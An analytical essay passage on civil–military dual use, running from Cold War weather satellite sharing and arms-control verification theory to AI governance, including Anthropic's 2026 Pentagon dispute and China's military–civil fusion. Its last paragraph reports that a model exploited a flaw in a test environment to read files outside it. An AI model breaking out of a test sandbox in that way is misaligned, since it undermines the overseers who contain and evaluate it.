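The armed forces also used the satellites in combat. In September 1964 Radio Hanoi stopped broadcasting North Vietnam's weather observations, which left American forecasters in Saigon with little reliable data. When American air strikes began in February 1965, the forecasters could not meet the demand for forecasts. In March the Air Force launched a satellite it could direct to photograph the region, and a ground station in Saigon soon supplied cloud data for North Vietnam within half an hour of receiving it. Commanders used the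 forecasts to cancel, delay or redirect bombing missions. By October the data was good enough that the armed forces cancelled their daily weather flights.

Hanoi's decision shows why a government can lose its incentive to share weather data in war. If it expects air raids, it may accept worse forecasts for itself in order to make bombing harder. The satellite then made withholding the data much less useful, because the Americans could see the clouds for themselves.

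### What a cloud picture gives away

The first military weather satellites could distinguish objects on the ground only if they were about 6 to 7 km apart. Even the improved versions of the early 1970s had a resolution of about 550 metres at best, enough to follow a weather front but far too coarse to identify a missile. A picture also reveals little about how to build the satellite that took it, although its quality gives some idea of how good the camera is, which embarrassed the Soviets in 1965.

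The American military was more concerned with hiding how it used the pictures than with hiding the pictures themselves. The weather satellites helped the National Reconnaissance Office decide which places to photograph and when. A list of those places would have shown the Soviets what American intelligence was looking for, but a picture of a hurricane over the Atlantic would not.

The military and civil programmes could safely use the same satellite design. In the mid-1960s the Commerce Department, which ran the civil weather service, pushed NASA to adopt what Hall calls "carbon copies" of the first military satellites. The first two operational copies flew in February 1966, and the second broadcast pictures directly to anyone below with the right receiver. Foreigners could therefore use its pictures without learning about the secret American programme that the design came from.

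The Air Force still worried about what the negotiators might concede. Before the Rome meeting, Dryden joked that he had suggested switching off a NASA weather satellite's sensors over the Soviet Union. According to Worthman, Lieutenant Colonel Trakowski of the Air Force rebuked him, because the armed forces regarded the right to observe from space as non-negotiable. They feared setting a precedent more than losing the cloud pictures, since an agreement to stop observing Soviet clouds could have supported a Soviet demand to stop observing Soviet missile sites.

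Shared forecasts can help a rival's armed forces, but they help much less when the rival has its own satellites and a global network of ground observations. The superpowers therefore gained little military advantage from sharing beyond what each could have managed alone.

### Merging the two American systems

American budget officials repeatedly asked why the country needed to pay for separate civil and military weather satellites. A government study in 1973 found that the cheapest solution was a single system managed by the Air Force. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, rejected this option because he thought it would violate the law that separated civil from military space activities. The State Department also warned of a bad reaction abroad. In 1974 the agencies agreed to use versions of the same spacecraft in two separate programmes.

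The systems then proved partly interchangeable. The last working military weather satellite failed in August 1980, and the Air Force had no replacement in orbit until December 1982. It relied mainly on satellites run by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civil weather agency, and these met most of its needs. But NOAA's satellites did not pass over the Soviet Union at the best times for planning spy photographs. One crossed at about 12:30 a.m. local time and another at 8:30 a.m., while the military had preferred about seven and eleven o'clock.

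In May 1994 President Clinton ordered the agencies to merge their programmes into the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System. NOAA had overall responsibility, and the Defense Department bought and launched the satellites. In 2001 Hall doubted that one satellite could satisfy everyone on schedule and at lower cost, because earlier attempts to build one weapon for every user had usually failed. By February 2010 the estimated cost had roughly doubled and the first launch was years late, so the Obama administration split the programme into civil and military parts again.

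Combining the programmes also brought a military condition into civil data sharing. Clinton's order required the United States to be able to deny important weather data to an adversary during a crisis or war. In 1998 NOAA and EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite organisation, agreed to divide polar-orbit coverage of the earth, with American instruments aboard European satellites. The agreement lets Washington require that data from those instruments be withheld from an adversary in a crisis, but it doesn't cover data from European instruments. Depending on the same system as civil users gave the armed forces more reason to want control over who received its data.

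### The 2025 dispute over military data

NOAA had routinely received data from the military satellites since December 1972, and hurricane forecasters had come to rely on it. The satellites' microwave sensors could show how a storm was developing beneath its cloud tops. By 2025 the satellites were more than a decade past their expected lifetime but still working.

That June the Navy centre in California that processed the data planned to shut down the system receiving it. The centre cited a serious cybersecurity risk to its computers, according to a NOAA notice (2025). After NASA asked for more time, the Navy postponed the shutdown to 31 July. NOAA (2025) assured users that the data was only one of many sources in its hurricane models, but the weather researcher Brian Tang told Michigan Public (2025) that having it through the peak of the Atlantic hurricane season was vital.

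The Navy changed its mind just before the deadline, after hearing from other parts of the government. It agreed to keep sending the data until the sensor failed or the programme ended in September 2026, according to Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025). Military Times' *Navy to stop sharing satellite weather data with NOAA* (2025) reported that NOAA would rely on newer military satellites as replacements, including WSF-M, which first flew in 2024.

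Even with the new satellites, NOAA still depended on the Navy. NOAA's *SSMI/S and WSF-M Data Outage* (2025) shows that a power problem at the same Navy centre cut off data from both the old satellites and WSF-M on 25 September 2025. Nobody was trying to deny data to an enemy. Civil forecasters lost their own military's data because of a fault, and two months earlier they had nearly lost it because the military had other priorities.

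### Why the exchange lasted

The exchange of weather data has outlasted most other cooperation between Washington and Moscow. The 1972 space agreement lapsed in 1982 and the cold line closed in 1984, but the World Weather Watch continued. Russia also remained in the WMO after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the commitment to share core data still applied. Membership is only weak evidence of how much data a country sends, since a government can remain a member while contributing less.

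Weather sharing, like the space station, lasted partly because the partners needed each other. The station's partners depended on shared machinery, while weather services depend on data that arrives every few hours and soon becomes useless. A country could not end that dependence by stockpiling old observations. Having many countries involved also made the exchange more robust. When the two superpowers quarrelled, each still wanted observations from everyone else, and leaving would have put those at risk too. This fits Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less when many states take part.

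Separate military satellites probably helped too. Because the American armed forces had their own weather data, they could let civil agencies share pictures without giving up control of the satellites they relied on in war. The arrangement was expensive, and it worked partly because the pictures forecasters most wanted to exchange had little to do with the secrets either side most wanted to protect.

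## When can outsiders tell civil from military use?

The weather exchange never required either superpower to prove what its satellites were for. An agreement that limits weapons does require some proof, which is hard to give when the technology also has civil uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why this problem ruined some negotiations and barely affected others. They start from a trade-off in which the access each side needs to catch cheating may also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

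Their explanation depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civil ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used (integration). The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring states need to detect cheating, and the more widely the technology is used, the more that monitoring reveals about the state being monitored. Talks are most likely to fail over a technology that has both problems.

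### What outsiders can see

Whether outsiders can tell civil from military use depends on four attributes of a technology. The first is its physical features. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, while a microbe that could serve as a weapon may look just like one in a medical laboratory. The second is whether the military and civil versions need different equipment and production methods. The third is deployment, since armed forces may keep a technology in different places or operate it differently than civilians do. The fourth is how quickly it can be converted from civil to military use, because a slow conversion gives other states more time to notice.

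Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and its satellites then spot a type of factory that nine out of ten cheating states would have. If only one honest state in a hundred would have such a factory, the chance of cheating rises to about 91 per cent. If six honest states in ten would have one, because civil industry needs the same buildings, the chance rises only to about 14 per cent. Sharper satellite images of the building wouldn't help. The government needs to see something that cheating and honest states do differently, which may require sending someone inside.

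### What inspectors might learn

Integration determines how much damage an inspector could do once inside. Integration depends on how many uses the technology has and how much each additional unit costs, because cheap technologies spread into more uses. *Dual Use Deception* uses drones as an example. An inspector who examines one armed drone may learn the weak points of others built with the same parts, or notice what else is kept at the base. A visit to a civil drone factory could reveal trade secrets, how many military drones the country could build in a war, and which buildings an enemy should bomb to stop it.

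Nuclear technology is powerful but has few uses, and states usually keep it separate from their other forces and industries. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many governments accepted nuclear inspections. A technology can also be more integrated into military life than civil life, or the reverse. Armies use artillery constantly, while its main civil use is setting off avalanches safely. Only a few specialised units handle chemical weapons, but the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

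Putting the two properties together gives four predictions:

| | Military and civil uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civil uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: states need little extra monitoring and lose little by allowing it | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
| **Many uses** | Modest prospects: inspections would reveal a lot, but states can restrict them or rely on their own intelligence | Worst prospects, the "dead zone": states need inspections that they can't afford to allow |

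Defeated countries sometimes have to accept inspections that others would refuse. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to decide which machines in Germany's factories were for making weapons and which were for general use. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster, who found that many machines could do both and that one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors made repeated surprise visits to check that factories had not gone back to military production.

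### Twenty-nine episodes

To test these predictions, the researchers looked at 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for carrying them. They split five of the technologies into two periods because their properties had changed, which gave 29 episodes:

| Type of technology | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on space technology before then |
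| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | Agreements on all 16, including ships, aircraft and artillery, but in three cases only ones imposed on defeated powers |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no means of verification; none on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later space technology |

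The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 show how states can limit a technology with many uses. They capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without providing for inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. When states needed inspections, they often restricted them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where and when inspectors could go, and the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles ended inspections after a set period.

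The researchers themselves scored 23 episodes as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. But a simple count of agreements supports one half of the theory much better than the other. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where military and civil uses were easy to tell apart, and in only four of the 11 where they were hard to distinguish.

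The evidence for integration is thinner. Among those 11 episodes, states reached agreements in three of the six with few uses and one of the five with many. If the four agreements had been spread among the 11 at random, a split at least this favourable to the theory would have occurred about 35 per cent of the time. The count covers only part of the theory, which also predicts what kind of verification an agreement will have, and the naval and European treaties fit that prediction well. The episodes also aren't fully independent, since a single treaty may limit several technologies.

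### Missiles and space launchers

Long-range missiles became easier to tell from civil rockets over time, but at first the two were often the same machines. A modified Soviet missile launched Sputnik in 1957, and modified Atlas missiles put the first American astronauts into orbit. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but it reported that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites.

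In January 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. A country could have evaded the freeze by stockpiling space rockets and converting them into missiles later, so the Americans wanted to monitor civil rockets too. Each side would declare the factories where it made missiles or space rockets, and announce its production plans and every launch. Inspectors would examine each rocket before launch. Governments could build as many space rockets as they liked, but would have to explain what each one was for.

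The Soviet Union rejected inspection, and the talks failed. It had another reason to refuse. It was behind in missiles and expected to catch up soon, and a freeze would have preserved the American lead.

The American government had doubts about its own proposal. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting in June 1964 shows that senior officials had not settled what controls to place on launchers, how far to limit research and testing, or whether inspectors would need aerial surveillance. They also worried that verification might compromise intelligence sources. In July, according to Vaynman and Volpe, officials noted that inspecting re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal secrets about the warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. This is a problem for the theory, which classes long-range rockets as a technology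 with few uses and therefore predicts that inspections will do limited harm. Inspectors can learn too much about the weapon itself even if they learn nothing about a country's other forces.

By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles had diverged. Space launchers had grown larger, still mostly used liquid fuel, and stood on well-known launch pads for days while crews prepared them and waited for good weather. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so armed forces put them in hardened underground silos and later on mobile launchers. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily distinguish the Soviet space programme from the missile programme.

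The United States then stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries limited their long-range missiles in the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979. Later treaties introduced missile inspections, but none required access to civil space launches or the factories that made civil rockets.

Better spy satellites could also explain why agreement became possible. *Dual Use Deception* counters that American satellites could already find the Soviet launch sites in 1962, and that the difficulty was telling what the rockets were for. This is convincing for the 1960s, but the article's own appendix says that in the 1970s the differences became easier to see as satellites improved. The changes in the rockets and the better cameras probably both mattered, because silos made missiles look different but satellites still had to photograph the silos.

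For now, a rocket on the back of a truck is a clear sign of a missile, but it will no longer be one if more countries launch space rockets from mobile launchers. Iran launched a satellite this way in 2020, and China has also used mobile launchers for space rockets.

### Satellites and the weapons that attack them

Military satellites became harder to tell from civil ones during the same period that missiles became easier to identify. In the 1960s most satellites could do only one job, and that job often determined the orbit. Spy satellites, for example, usually passed over the poles so that they would cover new territory as the earth turned. In 1969 an American analyst showed that public information was usually enough to work out a Soviet satellite's type.

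The superpowers agreed to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit but included no means of verifying the ban. American officials had considered inspecting launches but feared that the Soviets would then demand to inspect American spy satellites. They decided that their own intelligence was good enough, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts. They also thought the Soviets had little reason to cheat, since a missile was a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a warhead.

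In the 1970s satellites began to serve civil and military users at the same time, as the Global Positioning System later did. Spacecraft also became better at approaching each other in orbit, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, targeting and communications, and many businesses used them too. These changes moved space technology into what the theory calls the dead zone.

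In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civil but found no way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. They also suspected that the Soviets might hide weapons on ordinary satellites. The talks ended in 1979 without an agreement.

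The article counts two more failed rounds, in 1981–82 and 1987–89. The appendix describes the earlier one only as a series of Soviet proposals that the United States rejected, so it was barely a negotiation. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that letting the Soviets examine American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk" to secret information and might harm civil uses of space. The same objections blocked agreement in the later talks.

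The 1984 report is fairly weak evidence on its own, because an administration that didn't want a ban would have had good reason to emphasise the difficulty of verification. The Carter administration's records are more persuasive, because Carter's officials thought verifying a ban would be extremely difficult even though the administration wanted one.

### Technology or politics?

Politics offers a simpler explanation for many of these outcomes. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964, and relations between the superpowers worsened the next year as the Vietnam War escalated, according to the State Department. Relations improved in the early 1970s, when talks on missile limits succeeded, and broke down at the end of the decade, when the anti-satellite talks failed.

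Comparing agreements from the same period makes politics less convincing as a complete explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, when relations were still poor. They signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress. In 1987 they accepted detailed inspections of intermediate-range missiles but still could not agree on how to inspect spacecraft. In both 1979 and 1987, relations were the same for the issue they settled and the one they did not, so something about the weapons must have differed.

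That difference was not necessarily in how easily each side could verify an agreement. As armies came to rely on satellites, each superpower had more reason to want a weapon that could destroy the other's. The Soviet Union resumed tests of anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s, and the United States successfully tested one in 1985. High integration may therefore have blocked a ban by making the weapons more valuable, as well as by making inspections more revealing. The theory emphasises the danger of inspections, but the two effects are hard to separate in the history of these talks.

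The researchers also had to rely on judgement. Following their codebook, they weighed the attributes of each technology and rated it high or low, and anyone doing this today already knows which negotiations succeeded. The findings also depend on how they assign agreements to periods. The appendix lists the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned space-based missile defences, among the results of a period ending in 1970. Moving that treaty to the next period would put an agreement in the dead zone.

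Some of the theory's predictions are also hard to prove wrong. When a technology has few uses but the civil and military ones are hard to tell apart, the theory predicts a serious obstacle that states can sometimes overcome, so the success of nuclear safeguards and the failure of the 1964 missile freeze both count as strong support.

The theory is most convincing as an account of what makes agreements difficult, and Vaynman and Volpe say that technology doesn't determine the outcome. They left out technologies that can support or improve weapons but aren't weapons themselves, such as computer chips and high-performance computers. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, because most are widely used and hard to sort into civil and military, and no treaty limits them. But governments had little wish to limit them anyway, so the lack of a treaty would be weak evidence for the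 theory.

### Sharing a project and limiting a weapon

Apollo and Soyuz docked in 1975, just as space technology was becoming harder to classify. Three years later the same two countries began talks on anti-satellite weapons and could not agree on how to tell a peaceful spacecraft from a weapon. The joint mission had never needed an answer to that question. What each side has to find out about the other depends on what they have promised:

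| Agreement | What each side promised | What the others had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo–Soyuz | To build and fly a compatible spacecraft | Whether the parts fitted and the crews would be safe |
| Weather exchange | To send observations | Whether usable data arrived |
| Nuclear safeguards | To keep nuclear material out of bombs | Whether declared material was missing and whether there was any undeclared material |
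| SALT agreements | To keep long-range missiles within limits | How many missiles the rival had |
| Proposed anti-satellite ban | To have no weapons for attacking satellites | Whether any spacecraft could serve as one |

NASA could test the docking equipment itself, and the Soviets wanted the tests to succeed because their own crew's lives depended on them. NASA didn't have to establish that the Soviet armed forces had stopped using similar spacecraft, and everyone knew they hadn't. The 1984 report to Congress warned that a country could develop a satellite-killing spacecraft "under the guise" of routine docking, the skill the two crews had demonstrated together, and this was one of the reasons a weapons ban was so hard to verify.

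The theory still partly applies to civil cooperation. High integration matters because joint work on a widely used technology can cause leaks even without inspectors. Low distinguishability matters when a civil agreement includes a promise about use that someone has to check, as the nuclear agreements did and the space station agreement largely did not.

Avoiding the need for proof makes omission more likely, and Apollo–Soyuz did nothing to stop either country from building anti-satellite weapons.

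Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but their forecast is about limits on military AI. A civil agreement could avoid much of the verification problem if rivals only exchanged information or did research together. The problem would return if they also promised to keep the shared technology out of military use.

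## Is there a civil domain in AI to separate?

Rivals could cooperate on reactors, spacecraft and weather images because they could identify something civil to share or monitor, such as a photograph of clouds or a declared stock of fuel. This is harder with the most capable AI systems, since soldiers and civilians often use the same ones. Even so, laws and United Nations resolutions already distinguish military from non-military AI, and both the United States and China have supported some of these texts.

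### One model, many uses

A large language model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on enormous amounts of text, and then to follow instructions and decline some requests. No part of the file is civil or military. A model that can write software can also look for flaws in it, and one that can summarise company reports can also summarise intelligence reports. Whether a use is military depends mostly on the documents people give the model, the tools they connect to it and the network they run it on, all of which are outside the weights.

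Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, contrast AI with nuclear technology, where they see hard lines between peaceful and military work. They find no capability or "mode" that separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, because enrichment and reprocessing both have civil uses. But an inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while nobody can make a comparable measurement of a model's weights.

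In September 2026, the American AI company Anthropic offered one model as two products. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of a single model with "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic initially offered it only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

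A developer can therefore separate the uses of a model without building a second one. But Anthropic drew the line to prevent misuse, not to separate civil from military work. A biologist at a civil laboratory may need Mythos 5.1, while an army clerk could draft a supply order with Fable 5.1. The line is also hard to draw in places, because a request to find a flaw in a program may read the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code and accepts that its safeguards will block some harmless work elsewhere.

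Such safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy and cheaply train away many of the restrictions. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the armed forces' main research academy, had adapted an openly available version of Llama, a model made by the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could hardly enforce them once others had downloaded the weights. A civil product thus reached a rival's military researchers without any government agreeing to share it.

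### Why AI looks hard to control

Vaynman and Volpe predict that limits on military AI will face both problems their theory identifies. Inspectors would struggle to tell military AI from civil AI, because any sign of its purpose would be hidden inside the system. And AI will spread through so many weapons, offices and industries that letting a rival examine it could expose secrets far beyond what the agreement covers.

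The first half of the prediction holds up well against their four tests of distinguishability. A copy of a model's weights has no physical features that show whether it is for civil or military use. Civil and military versions share most of their training. Deployment differs, because armed forces run models on classified networks, but outsiders are least able to see those networks. Conversion between the two uses can be quick, because it may require only copying a file and changing the model's safeguards.

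Satellite pictures of a data centre would provide little evidence of cheating if honest and cheating states were equally likely to build one. Monitoring inside the building might provide better evidence, if the two sides could agree on how to do it.

The prediction about integration depends on how armed forces adopt AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, expect the most common uses to be commercial or non-weapon military ones, such as decision-support tools. They also argue that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Both points make a rival's inspectors more worrying, because a small insight into how a model works could be useful in many places.

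But Vaynman and Volpe's data did not include AI, which is closer to the computer chips they left out than to a weapon. Their forecast extrapolates from only five episodes in the dead zone, and it concerns limits on weapons, not civil cooperation.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, since a state can often observe what a rival does without knowing what it possesses. Klyman and Piliero make a similar proposal and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. But with this approach, a government usually discovers a violation only after the damage is done.

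### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments could still separate civil from military work by institution, as the United States did when it sent NASA to work with the Soviets. But no civil agency has a comparable role in AI, where companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The American armed forces also get much of the AI they use from civil companies, whereas the Soviet armed forces ran much of the civil work in their country's space programme.

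In July 2025, the Pentagon hired four of these companies, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025.

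Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

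Civil users sometimes faced tighter restrictions than the military did. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to give the agency suitable access.

### The 2026 dispute over permitted uses

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible.

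Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge noted the contradiction in treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

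Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that the companies' AI will run on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

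It is hard to tell how much the new suppliers conceded. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On paper, those limits cover much of what Anthropic had insisted on. But Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its contracts. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

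Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts. In August a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. In October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request in November.

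The Washington ruling bears on civil safety rules. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door into Claude and couldn't switch it off remotely. The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on old versions that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under the ruling, a company can pose a supply chain risk even if its intentions are good. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

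If training is a source of military risk, a civil agreement about how companies should train their models could be one too, because it might change what the military's next model will do without ever mentioning the armed forces. In October, 17 former national security officials warned that developers could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their brief supported Anthropic and argued about likely effects, so it is not evidence that developers have already weakened their safeguards.

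### China's military–civil fusion

China has an explicit policy of mixing civil and military technology, called military–civil fusion. It aims to move technology, people and facilities in both directions between the armed forces and the civil economy. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 began chairing a commission to oversee it. China's national AI plan, also from 2017, called for civil and military institutions to share AI research and resources.

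In a 2021 study for CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found that China's implementation of military-civil fusion was uneven, and that secrecy rules, bureaucratic obstacles and established state-owned contractors got in the way. They saw fusion as more of an ambition than an accomplished fact, and disputed the way American officials have often described the policy, as if anything a Chinese company invents were automatically available to the army.

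Later procurement records suggest that the policy has made some progress. In 2025 Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes remained leading suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership.

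This is fair evidence that private companies sell AI to the Chinese armed forces, but weaker evidence about China's best models. The most sensitive contracts probably never appear in public notices, and in a count of suppliers, a small firm selling transcription software counts as much as a major weapons contractor. Reuters found references to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, in about a dozen military tenders in 2025. But DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an army unit can use its models whether or not the company cooperates.

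Military-civil fusion therefore distinguishes China from the United States less than its name suggests, because both armed forces buy from civil companies. The two countries differ more clearly in what a company can do if it objects. Anthropic publicly refused its government's terms, sued and won one of its two cases, but still lost the Pentagon's business. A Chinese company would probably have far less room to refuse. An American official is unlikely to trust an assurance that a Chinese laboratory does only civil work, and the Pentagon's announcements give Chinese officials reason to doubt the same assurance about an American one.

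### Where the law already draws the line

Lawmakers and diplomats have divided military from civil AI anyway, by writing rules that leave the military part out:

| Text | What it leaves out | What it does for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2 (2024) | Systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Sets binding rules for AI systems and general-purpose models |
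| Council of Europe convention on AI, Article 3 (2024) | "Matters relating to national defence"; members may also leave out activities that protect national security | Commits members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN General Assembly resolution led by the United States (March 2024) | Everything outside the "non-military domain" | Encourages safe and trustworthy AI, without binding force |
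| UN General Assembly resolution led by China (July 2024) | Military AI | Encourages help for countries with less AI capacity, without binding force |
| Mandate of the UN scientific panel on AI (August 2025) | Everything outside the "non-military domain" | Has 40 experts summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year |

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. This scope leaves out most military use, such as an army's internal systems, without the need for an explicit exemption.

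Older treaties show that this approach can work for a technology with many uses. Horowitz and Kahn recommend the International Civil Aviation Organization as one model for AI governance. The 1944 treaty that created it applies only to civil aircraft, not those used in military, customs and police services. Nearly every country has joined, and none had to limit its air force. Aircraft are easier to sort into civil and military than AI models are, though, because air forces and airlines usually fly different ones.

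The EU Act handles the overlap best because of the word "exclusively". Under its recitals, a system supplied for both military and civil purposes is still covered by the Act, although the army's own use of it is not. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks if they put those models on the European market. Anthropic's system card lists the EU's code of practice for such models among the regimes its compliance framework addresses. A company can therefore run tests for a civil regulator on the same weights that an army later uses.

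The Act stops covering a military version once it leaves the civil market. A model built only for defence customers would probably fall outside the Act, as would one that an army trained for itself. The Council of Europe convention covers even less, because it excludes national defence altogether and most research on unreleased systems.

The United Nations resolutions don't define the limits of the "non-military domain". Each government can interpret the phrase in its own way, as with "peaceful purposes" in the space station agreement. The scientific panel can presumably report that a commercial model is good at finding software flaws, since that is a fact about a civil product. It is much less clear whether the panel could discuss how an army might exploit those flaws.

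### A separate track for military AI

Governments discuss the excluded military uses elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, supported the first summit's call to action. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

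The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Another resolution in 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva, where diplomats have also discussed autonomous weapons for years under a treaty on conventional weapons. None of these efforts has produced binding limits on military AI.

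### Easier to sign, but what is missing?

Leaving out military AI seems to make agreement easier, at least for China. In July 2024, China led a resolution on civil AI that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Two months later, it declined to endorse the blueprint for military AI in Seoul. Relations between the powers had hardly changed between the two decisions, so the subject of the text probably mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the blueprint's expectations of armies were more demanding than any in the resolution.

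American behaviour fits this explanation less well. The United States supported the civil resolutions and the Seoul blueprint in 2024 under President Biden. In February 2026, under President Trump, it declined to sign the declaration in A Coruña and voted against appointing the members of the UN's civil panel. The Trump administration objected to international oversight of AI in general, so excluding military uses could not win its support.

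How much the exclusions leave out depends on the danger, because some serious failures can begin before a model reaches an army. In its system card, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files outside that environment. Both cases arose in testing by a civil company and its partners, which a civil safety agreement could cover.

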